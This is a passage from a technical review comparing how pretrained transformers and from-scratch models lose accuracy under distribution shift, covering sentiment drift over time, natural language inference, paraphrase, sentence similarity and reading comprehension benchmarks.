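Two features of the study make its comparisons less certain. Twitter users do not mark their posts as bullish or bearish, so Mahrous and Di Pietro had GPT-5 label the tweets, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators 80% of the time. Some of the loss on Twitter may come from the switch to GPT-5's labels. The word-count model may also have been tested on more posts than the transformers. In the move to stocks, the 95% interval around its drop is about a quarter as wide as the others', which would normally require roughly sixteen times as many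 test posts, but the study reports the same sample sizes for every model.

### Shift over time

A classifier in use also has to label texts newer than its training data. In *Predict the Future from the Past?*, Guo, Hu and Yang (2023) measured the effect of this time gap using 418,893 StockTwits posts from 2014 to 2016. For each month, they trained models on data up to that month and tested them on held-out posts from the same month and the next.

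They tried three ways of using the data: training a new model on all months so far, training a new model on the latest month only, and updating the previous month's model with the latest posts. They did not use the third method for logistic regression or the LSTM, whose vocabularies depend on the training data. In the table, the first score is for the same month and the second is for the next month. Each is an F1 score averaged over bullish and bearish posts and over 35 months.

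| Model | All months so far | Latest month only | Previous model, updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word counts | 62.3 → 61.2 | 68.7 → 63.1 | – |
| LSTM | 73.6 → 71.0 | 67.5 → 62.2 | – |
| BERT | 67.4 → 66.2 | 72.5 → 67.8 | 79.1 → 75.8 |
| RoBERTa | 69.9 → 68.9 | 74.3 → 70.3 | 80.4 → 77.9 |
| FinBERT (pretrained on financial text) | 64.9 → 63.9 | 71.0 → 65.6 | 76.7 → 73.3 |

Pretraining reduces the drop in score only a little. When trained on one month of data, logistic regression loses 5.6 points, the LSTM and FinBERT 5.4, BERT 4.7 and RoBERTa 4.0. When trained on all months so far, logistic regression and BERT both lose 1.2 points, and the LSTM scores higher on the next month than any of the transformers. These losses are source drops, but nearly every month serves as both source and target, so differences in difficulty between months mostly cancel out.

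The transformers' best results all come from updating an earlier model. RoBERTa's best next-month score is 7 points above the LSTM's, but some of that lead may come from the training schedule, since the LSTM was never updated this way.

Most of the loss is on bearish posts, which are the minority. With one month of training data, the F1 score for bearish posts falls by 10.0 points for logistic regression and 6.8 for RoBERTa, while both lose only about 1 point on bullish posts.

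The logistic regression's weights suggest why a month makes a difference. Its 30 most important words include "bulls", "bears" and "dump", but most are neutral terms such as "kellogg", "caterpillar" and various stock codes. A company's name predicts a bullish post only while investors are optimistic about that company. Fine-tuned transformers seem to learn some of the same short-lived associations. Guo and colleagues measured how much the link between words and labels changed from one month to the next, and BERT and RoBERTa tended to lose more performance when the change was larger (rank correlations of 0.39 and 0.35).

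GPT-3.5, a large language model, was given two labelled examples in its prompt and no further training. It scored 66.4 on the same month and 67.5 on the next, so its performance did not drop. But its pretraining data covered the years in question, and updated versions of BERT, RoBERTa and FinBERT were all more accurate.

Over longer periods, the benefit of pretraining can be much larger. In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) divided Amazon reviews from 2001 to 2018 into three-year blocks and tested models on blocks later than their training data. One of their LSTMs started from random word vectors, so it used no outside text. They also tested ELMo, which supplies word vectors from a pretrained LSTM. The scores below are F1 on negative reviews, which make up about a fifth of the data.

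| Model | Trained 2001–03, tested 2004–06 | Trained 2001–03, tested 2016–18 | Trained 2013–15, tested 2016–18 | Gain from newer training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, random vectors | 41.6 | 37.7 | 59.7 | 22.0 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 44.9 | 42.8 | 64.7 | 21.9 |
| LSTM, GloVe and ELMo | 55.3 | 57.5 | 69.1 | 11.6 |
| BERT Base | 63.1 | 65.9 | 75.2 | 9.3 |
| RoBERTa Base | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 | 5.0 |

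The last column, calculated from the other scores, is close to a target drop. It compares an old model with a recently trained one on the same reviews. The old RoBERTa model scores 5 points lower than its recent counterpart, and the old LSTMs score 22 points lower. GloVe embeddings, which were trained on an enormous corpus, raise the LSTM's scores but don't reduce this loss.

The old models' own scores show little of this. The LSTMs' scores fell by 2 to 4 points between 2004–06 and 2016–18, and the pretrained models' scores rose. BERT's and RoBERTa's pretraining data overlaps with the test years, which could have helped them. Agarwal and Nenkova think this overlap is unlikely to explain the results, partly because ELMo's scores also rose on 2016–18 reviews, which are newer than its pretraining text.

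Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022), in *Building for Tomorrow*, reached a less favourable conclusion about pretraining. They trained models on single years of tweets (2013 to 2020) and Amazon book reviews (2000 to 2018), then tested them on every other year. Scores dropped by broadly similar amounts for all the models, from TF-IDF classifiers, LSTMs and ConvNets to BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They fell modestly on tweets and hardly at all on later book reviews. The model that was most accurate on its training year was usually also the most accurate on other years.

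The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Alkhalifa and colleagues measured the source drop, which compares a model's score on other years with its score on the year it was trained on. By that measure, Agarwal and Nenkova's LSTMs also lost little. The book reviews were also easier, because Alkhalifa and colleagues kept only one-star and five-star reviews, and because the vocabulary shrank over the years, so later reviews contained few new words.

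In a third study, *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained small networks with different encoders to predict star ratings for Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023. All the networks used word vectors from the same frozen RoBERTa model, so none was from-scratch in the usual sense, and any differences come from how the networks combined the vectors. Scores are squared errors in stars, averaged with equal weight for each of the five ratings, and lower is better.

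A small recurrent network of the same family as the LSTM had an error of 0.68 on reviews from its training period and 0.80 on later ones. A network that averaged the vectors went from 0.76 to 0.83. The recurrent network's error rose more, which fits Holzinger and Colletti's conclusion that the models that fit the training period most closely decay fastest, but on average it was still the more accurate of the two on future reviews. When the training data came only from the first half of 2014, however, its later error was 1.07, compared with 0.97 to 1.02 for three networks that averaged the vectors.

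## How do the models compare on inference, paraphrase and sentence similarity?

Inference, paraphrase and sentence similarity require a model to compare two sentences, and single words help less than in sentiment analysis, where a word such as "lacks" often reveals the sentiment of a review. When trained on one large inference dataset and tested on another, BERT loses about half as much accuracy as from-scratch models. On paraphrase, pretrained transformers are more accurate than from-scratch models but lose about as much accuracy under shift. Their lead is largest on sentence similarity, partly because the from-scratch models in that comparison were unusually weak.

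Natural language inference has three labels: entailment if the first sentence (the premise) makes the second (the hypothesis) true, contradiction if it makes it false, and neutral if it does neither. In SNLI, for example, "A young family enjoys feeling ocean waves lap at their feet" entails "A family is at the beach".

In paraphrase detection, "How can I learn to swim?" and "What is the best way to learn swimming?" count as a match. Sentence similarity replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score from 0 to 5. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) gives a 4 to the pair "Two boys on a couch are playing video games" and "Two boys are playing a video game" because only an unimportant detail differs.

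### From one inference dataset to another

*Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) compares the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa with two from-scratch models, decomposable attention and ESIM. Both from-scratch models start from GloVe vectors and use attention to match words between the two sentences. The study mainly examines whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but it also reports the accuracies, in percent and averaged over five training runs.

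| Model | SNLI → SNLI | SNLI → MNLI | Quora → Quora | Quora → Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 84.63 | 57.12 | 85.85 | 83.36 |
| ESIM | 88.32 | 60.91 | 87.75 | 84.00 |
| BERT Base | 90.04 | 73.52 | 90.27 | 87.63 |
| RoBERTa Base | 91.23 | 78.79 | 91.11 | 86.72 |

ESIM loses 27.4 points from SNLI to MNLI, while BERT loses 16.5 and RoBERTa 12.4. ESIM trails BERT by less than 2 points on SNLI but by almost 13 on MNLI.

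MNLI is also the harder dataset, so these source drops exaggerate the effect of the shift. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) trained six models on each dataset in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, so target drops can be calculated too. Two of the models, BiLSTM-max and HBMP, use LSTMs to encode each sentence separately. KIM resembles ESIM but adds knowledge about word relations from the database WordNet, and another version of ESIM adds word vectors from ELMo, the pretrained LSTM. Each drop column lists the shift from SNLI to MNLI first.

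| Model | SNLI → SNLI | SNLI → MNLI | MNLI → MNLI | MNLI → SNLI | Source drops | Target drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-max | 86.1 | 55.7 | 73.1 | 63.8 | 30.4, 9.3 | 17.4, 22.3 |
| HBMP | 86.6 | 56.3 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 30.3, 7.9 | 16.9, 21.3 |
| ESIM | 88.0 | 59.2 | 76.8 | 66.4 | 28.8, 10.4 | 17.6, 21.6 |
| KIM | 88.6 | 61.7 | 77.3 | 68.5 | 26.9, 8.8 | 15.6, 20.1 |
| ESIM with ELMo | 88.6 | 64.2 | 80.2 | 69.1 | 24.4, 11.1 | 16.0, 19.5 |
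| BERT Base | 90.4 | 75.5 | 84.0 | 80.4 | 14.9, 3.6 | 8.5, 10.0 |

BERT loses 9 points on average over both directions, and the other models lose 18 to 20. BERT's advantage remains when measured by target drop, unlike in the ReCoRD results. Both training sets are large (about 550,000 and 390,000 pairs). ELMo's vectors reduce ESIM's average loss by only 2 points, a much smaller benefit than on old Amazon reviews.

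Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that training on several genres helps, because the models lose less when they move from MNLI, which has many genres, to SNLI, which has one. The target drops suggest the opposite, since every model falls further short of its attainable score on SNLI than on MNLI. The source drop does not show this because SNLI is easier.

Small differences between the from-scratch models probably mean little. An ESIM trained on MNLI scored 66.4% on SNLI here but 60.7% in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017).

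BERT's advantage almost disappears on a third dataset, SICK, built automatically from image and video descriptions. The models trained on SNLI score 53 to 57% there, with BERT at 56.9% and BiLSTM-max at 54.5%. Training on both SNLI and MNLI raises BERT only to 59.1%. Yet SICK isn't especially hard, since a model that just averages word vectors reached 84.6% when trained on SICK itself in *Towards Universal Paraphrastic Sentence Embeddings* (Wieting, Bansal and colleagues, 2015).

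A likely reason is that SNLI and SICK define contradiction differently. In SNLI, two sentences usually count as contradictory if they can't describe the same scene. SICK uses a narrower, more logical definition. In one SICK pair, one sentence describes a cowboy and the other a cowgirl, each riding a horse and cornering a barrel. The correct label is neutral, presumably because there could be two riders, but BERT predicted a contradiction. Better general knowledge of English would not fix this error, just as it would not fix the one on the mascara review that says "doesn't run".

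Other errors are clear mistakes, such as BERT's prediction that a sentence about a blond child on a slide entails one about a child with dark hair. SICK labels that pair a contradiction, which seems inconsistent with its neutral label for the cowboy and cowgirl pair.

### From one genre to another

A change of genre within MNLI has almost no effect. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned four transformers on pairs based on telephone conversations and tested them on two other genres.

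| Model | Telephone | Letters | Face-to-face |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 77.5 | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| BERT Base | 81.4 | 82.3 | 80.8 |
| BERT Large | 84.0 | 85.1 | 83.2 |
| RoBERTa | 89.6 | 90.0 | 89.4 |

MNLI's development set has 2,000 pairs per genre. At that size, the 95% margin of error on a BERT Base source drop is about ±2.4 points, which is larger than the biggest change in the table, 1.9 points.

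From-scratch models are just as stable between these genres as pretrained transformers. Williams and colleagues, who created MNLI, trained three models with GloVe vectors on five genres and tested them on those five and on five new ones. ESIM scored 72.3% on the familiar genres and 72.1% on the new ones. An LSTM scored 66.9% on both, and a model that adds up word vectors scored 64.8% and 64.5%. Trained only on telephone conversations, the last model did almost a point better on face-to-face conversations than on telephone ones. The stable scores therefore show that the shift is mild. They don't show that pretraining protects against it, although Hendrycks and colleagues take the pretrained models' results as evidence that such models withstand many kinds of shift.

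The shift is mild partly because all of MNLI comes from one collection effort. Williams and colleagues took the premises from ten sources, but the same group of 387 crowd workers wrote the hypotheses under similar instructions. Changing the genre therefore affects the premises much more than the hypotheses or the meaning of the labels. Writing habits that help a model guess the label also persist across genres. For example, 48% of MNLI pairs containing a negation are contradictions, compared with about a third of all pairs.

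Moving from SNLI to MNLI changes the type of text as well as the collection effort, since SNLI's premises are all image captions. They describe visible scenes and average 14 words, against 22 for MNLI's premises. Modal verbs such as "should" appear in 28% of MNLI pairs and verbs of belief such as "think" in 19%, but each appears in fewer than 1% of SNLI pairs. Williams and colleagues also trained their word-vector model on similar amounts of data from single genres. The version trained on SNLI did worse on every MNLI genre than versions trained on any one MNLI genre, so captions are unusually far from the other genres. The two datasets used very similar instructions, so the difference in text probably explains much of the loss, but no experiment here separates its effect from that of differences in the writers' habits.

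### Paraphrase

Pretraining does not shrink the drop in accuracy on paraphrase. When Desai and Durrett tested models trained on pairs of Quora questions on pairs of tweets, the from-scratch models lost 2.5 points (decomposable attention) and 3.8 points (ESIM), while the pretrained models lost 2.6 (BERT) and 4.4 (RoBERTa). The pretrained models were still 3 to 4 points more accurate than the from-scratch models on the tweets, but they had a similar lead on Quora.

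RoBERTa's larger drop may not be meaningful. These scores come from half of the available evaluation data, and on the other half, which Desai and Durrett used for development, RoBERTa lost less than BERT (3.8 points versus 4.2).

The small drops are hard to interpret for two reasons. No model was trained on the Twitter pairs, so the target drop is unknown. The study also doesn't report the share of paraphrases in either dataset. The Twitter pairs come from *A Continuously Growing Dataset of Sentential Paraphrases* (2017), which matched tweets that link to the same web address, and two such tweets can have quite different meanings. If most pairs in a test set are not paraphrases, a model can score well by labelling nearly every pair as a non-paraphrase, and its score will fall little when the source changes.

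Desai and Durrett also tested the models on choosing the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence, where guessing would score 25%. BERT fell from 79.4% on the original test to 34.5% on a newer one, HellaSWAG, and ESIM fell from 52.1% to 32.1%. But HellaSWAG's examples exploit known weaknesses of pretrained models, so it is an adversarial test rather than a natural shift.

### Sentence similarity

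The largest contrast in the 2020 study is on STS-B, the sentence similarity benchmark. Hendrycks and colleagues used four of its sources: image captions (Images), one-sentence descriptions of short videos (MSRvid), news headlines (Headlines) and sentences from news articles (MSRpar). The scores are Pearson correlations between the model's ratings and human ratings, multiplied by 100, so 100 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. Each cell gives the score on the source the model was trained on, then the score on the new source.

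| Model | Images → MSRvid | MSRvid → Images | Headlines → MSRpar | MSRpar → Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 39.7 → 4.4 | 60.7 → 19.3 | 26.8 → 10.1 | 47.0 → −9.7 |
| Average, word2vec | 61.4 → 11.3 | 68.7 → 23.7 | 58.9 → 19.1 | 27.0 → 12.7 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 75.7 → 38.3 | 85.9 → 45.6 | 66.2 → −1.9 | 46.7 → 10.3 |
| ConvNet, word2vec | 81.8 → 62.0 | 85.0 → 54.3 | 67.4 → 9.8 | 49.8 → 23.7 |
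| Average, GloVe | 61.2 → 6.1 | 66.8 → 11.1 | 53.4 → 25.9 | 50.9 → 7.0 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 79.8 → 43.1 | 85.6 → 49.0 | 69.9 → 25.4 | 46.7 → 15.6 |
| ConvNet, GloVe | 81.8 → 57.8 | 87.4 → 51.9 | 69.6 → 10.9 | 46.2 → 30.6 |
| BERT Base | 91.8 → 89.5 | 92.4 → 85.8 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 78.8 → 73.0 |
| BERT Large | 92.8 → 90.5 | 93.9 → 86.8 | 88.3 → 63.6 | 81.6 → 71.7 |
| RoBERTa | 94.2 → 94.3 | 94.9 → 90.4 | 91.3 → 75.5 | 86.8 → 83.9 |

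On average over the four shifts, the from-scratch models lose 33 to 46 points and the transformers lose 6 to 11. From Headlines to MSRpar, the word2vec LSTM falls from 66.2 to −1.9, so its ratings on MSRpar are essentially unrelated to the human ones. BERT Large falls from 88.3 to 63.6 and RoBERTa from 91.3 to 75.5. MSRpar is harder than Headlines for every model except the bag of words, but that explains only part of the LSTM's fall. An LSTM trained on MSRpar scores 46.7 there, 48.6 points more than the one trained on Headlines. This gap, the target drop, is 18.0 points for BERT Large and 11.3 for RoBERTa.

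The test sets are small, but not small enough to explain this difference. According to Cer and colleagues, the benchmark has 250 test pairs for each of the two news sources. With that many pairs, the 95% interval is about −14 to 11 for the LSTM and 56 to 70 for BERT Large.

The training sets are also small, with about 2,000 pairs for Headlines and 1,000 for each of the other three sources. This makes the task very hard for an encoder that has to learn from labelled data alone. SNLI has several hundred times as many pairs, and from-scratch models score within a few points of BERT there when there is no shift.

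### Does encoding the sentences separately explain the gap?

Part of the gap could come from the from-scratch models' separate encoding of the two sentences, since the transformers encode both together. The from-scratch models rate similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two sentence vectors, u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The encoder processes each sentence separately, so what it keeps from one can't depend on the other. This could matter a lot on MSRpar, because Agirre, Cer and colleagues (2012), in *SemEval-2012 Task 6*, selected pairs with fairly similar wording whether or not they were paraphrases, so a model often has to detect which detail differs.

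*Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) tested the effect of this design by comparing separate and joint encoding with BERT. On STS-B without a shift, separate encoding was no worse when the models trained only on that benchmark. With BERT Base, its rank correlation was 84.7, against 84.3 for joint encoding. When both versions first trained on inference data, joint encoding scored 3 points higher.

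They then compared joint and separate encoding on pairs of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. With all three topics in the training data, the two designs' Pearson correlations were within a point of each other. When they trained the models on two topics and tested them on the third, joint encoding was clearly better. For BERT Base, the correlation fell from 77.2 to 58.5 with joint encoding and from 76.6 to 52.3 with separate encoding. For BERT Large, it fell from 78.7 to 62.0 with joint encoding and from 77.9 to 53.8 with separate encoding.

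Separate encoding therefore hurts performance, mainly under shift, but it lowered BERT's scores by only 6 to 8 points. On STS-B, every transformer beats the best from-scratch model by at least 27 points on every new source. The inference results also suggest that joint encoding alone would not close the gap. ESIM compares the two sentences word by word, yet its scores fall on the target data by almost the same amounts as those of BiLSTM-max, which makes no such comparison.

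A bigger problem is that training seems to have made the from-scratch models worse on new sources than no training at all. Wieting and colleagues scored 63.9 on MSRvid by averaging ready-made GloVe vectors and comparing the averages by cosine, with no training on similarity. The averaged GloVe model from Hendrycks and colleagues scored 66.8 on MSRvid when trained on MSRvid, but 6.1 when trained on Images.

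The same is true of the other sources. Untrained averages of GloVe vectors scored 47.7 on MSRpar, 61 to 68 on sets of image captions and 60 to 64 on sets of headlines, while the best from-scratch models trained on a different source scored 25.9, 54.3 and 30.6 respectively. The test samples are not identical, since Wieting and colleagues used the original datasets from which STS-B takes its pairs, but that is unlikely to explain differences as large as those on the news sources. Even a count of shared words, with no training or word vectors, scored 43 on MSRpar in the baseline test by Agirre and colleagues.

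More paraphrase data makes a simple model much stronger. Wieting and colleagues trained word vectors on about 3 million pairs of phrases with similar meanings, and again averaged the vectors and compared the averages by cosine. This model scored 70 to 75 on headlines, about the same as the BERT models trained on MSRpar, which scored 72 to 73. On MSRpar it scored 42.6, still well behind BERT. LSTMs trained on the same phrases matched averaging on held-out phrases but did much worse on most of the similarity datasets, scoring 9 to 16 on MSRpar.

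The LSTMs did poorly largely because of how they were trained. Wieting and Gimpel (2017), in *Revisiting Recurrent Networks for Paraphrastic Sentence Embeddings*, trained an LSTM on whole sentences instead of phrases, and used dropout (randomly switching off parts of the input) and randomly shuffled the words to discourage memorisation. Its average score over 22 similarity datasets rose from 54.2 to 68.4, level with word averaging. The LSTM still encoded each sentence separately.

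The pretrained transformers in the 2020 study beat untrained GloVe averages on sentence similarity under shift, by about 8 to 30 points on all four sources. That is a fairer measure of their advantage than the 77-point gap between RoBERTa and the word2vec LSTM on MSRpar.

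## How do the models compare on reading comprehension?

In reading comprehension, a system has to pick out the words in a passage that answer a question. Pretrained models do this better than from-scratch models on both familiar and unfamiliar text, but most of their lead on unfamiliar text is what we would expect from their scores on familiar text. The pattern is similar on the news articles in ReCoRD.

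Most of the evidence comes from Miller and colleagues, who tested over 100 systems submitted to the public SQuAD leaderboard since 2016. The systems range from early recurrent networks to later pretrained transformers such as BERT and XLNet.

The main score is again called F1, but here it measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. If P is the share of the system's words that appear in the reference and R is the share of the reference's words that the system found, then

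F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

For a question about how many kids Robert F. Kennedy had, the reference answer is "11". A system that answers "11 kids" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 67 out of 100. Under exact match, the stricter metric used for ReCoRD, it would score 0.

### Four new test sets

Existing question-answering datasets usually differ in more than their text. Even human scores differ by about 10 points between SQuAD and NewsQA, a dataset built on CNN articles.

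Miller and colleagues repeated the original SQuAD procedure on new text. They took passages from Wikipedia, 2015 New York Times articles, January 2016 Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, and matched the passage lengths to SQuAD's. Crowd workers used the original interface and instructions, at the original pay adjusted for inflation. For each passage, one worker wrote and answered up to five questions, and at least two others answered the same questions. This produced about 8,000 questions for Wikipedia and 10,000 for each of the other sources.

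The new Wikipedia set is the control. If the repeated procedure had differed from the original in some important way, scores on this set would have fallen much further than they did. They fell by only 1.5 points on average, so any much larger drop on the other three sets must come from the source text, including the different questions people ask about it.

For the human baseline, three of the researchers each answered 500 practice questions and compared their answers with the references. They then answered about 1,000 questions from each test set. The table gives their average F1 and the F1 of four of the systems. BiDAF is a recurrent network from 2016 that learns the task from scratch on top of static word vectors. The second system adds ELMo, the pretrained LSTM, to BiDAF.

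| System | SQuAD | New Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 59.6 | 56.2 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 82.7 | 72.6 | 69.2 |
| BERT Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 81.2 | 80.8 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 92.1 |

On average, the systems scored 3.8 points lower on the New York Times than on SQuAD, 14.0 points lower on Reddit and 17.4 points lower on Amazon. People's scores dropped by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points, respectively. XLNet-123 matches people on SQuAD but scores 6 points lower than they do on Amazon and 7 points lower on Reddit.

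Nobody trained a model on the new sources, so the target drops are unknown.

### Points lost and errors gained

The pretrained systems lose fewer points on Amazon, but their shortfall, meaning the distance between their score and 100, starts smaller and grows by a larger proportion. Whether they are more robust therefore depends on the measure. The table gives both measures for each system. The growth figures are new calculations from the published scores.

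| System | Points lost, SQuAD to Amazon | Growth in shortfall, SQuAD to Amazon | Growth in shortfall, new Wikipedia to Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 21.0 | 1.9-fold | 1.9-fold |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 16.7 | 2.2-fold | 1.9-fold |
| BERT Large | 11.9 | 2.6-fold | 2.1-fold |
| XLNet-123 | 9.2 | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| People | 3.0 | 1.6-fold | 1.0-fold |

XLNet-123 loses fewer than half as many points as BiDAF, but its shortfall from a perfect score grows by a larger factor. It rises 2.8-fold, from 5.1 to 14.3, while BiDAF's rises 1.9-fold, from 22.8 to 43.8. A developer who used the SQuAD score to estimate how many answers would need correcting would therefore underestimate by a larger factor with XLNet-123, but would still have far fewer answers to correct.

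The last column compares Amazon with the new Wikipedia set, which is fairer because the same procedure produced both. People and XLNet-123 each lose 2.7 points between SQuAD and the new Wikipedia set, perhaps because the new reference answers are a little less consistent. This loss barely changes BiDAF's large shortfall but increases XLNet-123's by half. From the new Wikipedia set to Amazon, the shortfall of all four systems roughly doubles, while that of people hardly changes.

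### One trend line for old and new systems

In the trend lines from Miller and colleagues, SQuAD scores account for 97% of the variation in scores on the New York Times, 90% on Reddit and 89% on Amazon. Old and new systems follow the same lines, so pretraining seems to add little effective robustness.

Adding ELMo to a version of DocQA, the older system in the ReCoRD comparison, mostly moves it along the trend lines. Without ELMo, it scores 81.0 on SQuAD, 77.5 on the New York Times and 65.8 on Reddit. ELMo's vectors raise its SQuAD score by 4.9 points. Based on the slopes of the trend lines, the expected gains are 5.0 points on the New York Times and 5.8 on Reddit. The actual gains are 5.2 and 6.8, so little of the improvement counts as effective robustness.

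Comparing systems with nearly equal SQuAD scores supports the same conclusion. BERT-Independent, a weak BERT system, scores 86.7 on SQuAD and 71.8 on Amazon. Five other systems, none listed as using BERT, score within 0.2 points of it on SQuAD and between 66.6 and 72.0 on Amazon, which puts BERT-Independent near the top of their range but within it.

Few systems can be matched in this way, because most BERT systems score above 90 on SQuAD and older systems score below that. The relationship between SQuAD and Amazon scores may also be curved. Each extra point on SQuAD goes with 1.5 extra points on Amazon between BiDAF and the ELMo system, 1.7 between the ELMo system and BERT Large, and 2.2 between BERT Large and XLNet-123. This could mean that the newest systems are rising above the old trend, or it could be an effect of the scale, since a point is harder to gain near 100. The scale explanation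 seems more likely, because a straight line explains 94% of the variation in the Amazon scores when scores are plotted on a probit scale, which is similar to log-odds.

Some individual systems are far from the line. An ensemble of Match-LSTM, a recurrent network from 2016, scores about the same as BiDAF on SQuAD but 5 points higher on Reddit, where it drops 12.2 points, almost as little as BERT Large (11.5). The original XLNet submission, which had the highest SQuAD score, falls below the line. On the New York Times, it lost 10.7 F1 points and nearly 40 exact-match points, while XLNet-123 lost only 2.2 F1 points. The original XLNet presumably found roughly the right words but often got the start or end of the answer wrong. Correcting for unusual characters in the text did not remove the drop.

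*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that pairs of systems with more similar answers on SQuAD also give more similar answers on Amazon, and the relationship is again close to a straight line. Measuring agreement requires no reference answers, so a developer may be able to use it to estimate a drop in performance before labelling any new data.

Pretraining is an effective way to improve a from-scratch system's scores on unfamiliar text. XLNet-123 scores almost 30 points higher than BiDAF on Amazon. But progress along this line would not have brought the systems level with people, who score well above the line on all three new sources.

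### Explanations that failed

Because only the source text changed, some visible property of the questions might explain the drops, and Miller and colleagues tested several. They sorted the questions into categories, measured each system's score in every category on SQuAD, and calculated what its overall score would be if only the mix of categories changed. In their example, a system scores 100 on one type of answer and 75 on another. If the harder type goes from 50% to 70% of the test, the predicted score falls from 87.5 to 82.5.

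None of the categories explained much of the drop in scores. On Reddit, where the systems lost 14.0 points on average, the change in answer types (people, places, numbers and so on) predicted a loss of 2 to 3 points, and differences in grammar between the question and the sentence containing the answer predicted a loss of 1.9. Passage length didn't explain the drops either.

Differences in the reasoning needed to answer questions predicted virtually no loss in performance, although they had looked like a more promising explanation. In hand-labelled samples of 192 questions per test set, 8% of SQuAD questions required general knowledge to connect their wording to that of the passage, compared with 20% of Reddit questions and 19% of Amazon questions.

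This method can only detect a change in the mix of questions. Its failure suggests that the systems do worse on the same kinds of questions when the passage is a product review or a forum post. Faulty questions are not the cause, at least on Amazon. The researchers checked 1,839 of those questions by hand, and removing faulty questions and answers changed the average score by less than 0.1 points. They also found that systems lost proportionally less on questions where the crowd workers all gave the same answer, so ambiguity or difficulty explains some of the loss.

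### Training on several datasets

Another possibility is that SQuAD is too narrow to teach a system to answer questions in general. In the *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, a competition run by Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019), ten teams trained systems on six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD. The organisers then scored the systems on twelve other datasets, whose texts ranged from biology textbooks to film plots and transcribed lectures.

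The best entry, D-Net, averaged 72.5 F1 on the new datasets, compared with 61.8 for the organisers' BERT Large and 58.5 for their BERT Base. It also led on the six familiar datasets, with 84.1 compared with 76.3 and 74.7. The entries ranked in nearly the same order on familiar and new data. Fisch and colleagues attribute much of the difference between entries to the choice of pretrained model, since the top three all used XLNet.

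BERT Large also received extra training on each of six target datasets, using between 674 and 2,948 examples. D-Net scored higher on five of the six without training on any of those examples, though BERT Large was easy to beat with so little target data.

Miller and colleagues ran five of the competition's systems on test sets they had built, and only some rose above the trend line. The clearest case was Delphi, which is based on XLNet. It scores 94.7 on SQuAD, about the same as XLNet-123, but beats it by 2.0 points on Amazon and 3.1 on Reddit. No system from the SQuAD leaderboard scores higher than Delphi on either source, though Delphi is still more than 4 points behind people on both. A BERT system trained on all six datasets shows smaller gains over one from the SQuAD leaderboard. It scores 93.4 on SQuAD, 82.9 on Amazon and 84.0 on Reddit, compared with 93.3, 82.5 and 82.2, so the extra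 datasets helped more on Reddit than on Amazon.

### From one question-answering dataset to another

None of the competition systems whose design is known was trained from scratch. Talmor and Berant (2019) compare pretrained and from-scratch models in *MultiQA*. They trained DocQA and BERT Base on 75,000 examples from each of several datasets, then tested them on the others without further training. They also trained both models on each target dataset, so the target drops can be calculated.

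The scores below are percentages of exact matches. In each pair, the first number is for the model trained on the source and the second for the same kind of model trained on the target. SearchQA and TriviaQA contain trivia questions, and HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia paragraph. "Snippets" are the short extracts a search engine returns.

| Shift | DocQA | BERT Base | Target drops, DocQA and BERT |
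|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA → SQuAD | 41.9, 68.0 | 60.4, 78.0 | 26.1, 17.6 |
| HotpotQA → SQuAD | 38.3, 68.0 | 54.5, 78.0 | 29.7, 23.5 |
| SQuAD → NewsQA | 23.4, 36.5 | 31.8, 46.0 | 13.1, 14.2 |
| SQuAD → TriviaQA with Wikipedia pages | 20.9, 41.6 | 33.4, 50.1 | 20.7, 16.7 |
| TriviaQA with snippets → SearchQA | 38.5, 51.3 | 39.2, 52.2 | 12.8, 13.0 |
| SQuAD → SearchQA | 9.5, 51.3 | 8.4, 52.2 | 41.8, 43.8 |
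| Average of all 28 shifts between large datasets | 21.3, 46.2 | 27.3, 51.6 | 24.9, 24.3 |

BERT scores 6.0 points higher than DocQA on average under shift, and Talmor and Berant conclude that it substantially improves generalisation. But BERT also scores 5.4 points higher when both models train on the target dataset, so the average target drop (the gap between a model's scores in these two settings) is almost the same, at 24.9 points for DocQA and 24.3 for BERT. BERT does somewhat better in relative terms, keeping 53% of the score it gets when trained on the target, compared with 46% for DocQA.

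BERT's lead also depends on the type of text. Talmor and Berant found a large lead on news and most of the Wikipedia datasets but a modest one on web snippets, and they suggest that BERT works best on text like its pretraining corpus. The same pattern appears without any shift, when both models train on the target dataset. BERT then leads by 8.5 to 10 points on SQuAD, NewsQA and TriviaQA with Wikipedia pages, but by less than 2 points on the two snippet datasets. HotpotQA doesn't fit this explanation, because its text is from Wikipedia but BERT leads by only 1.7 points.

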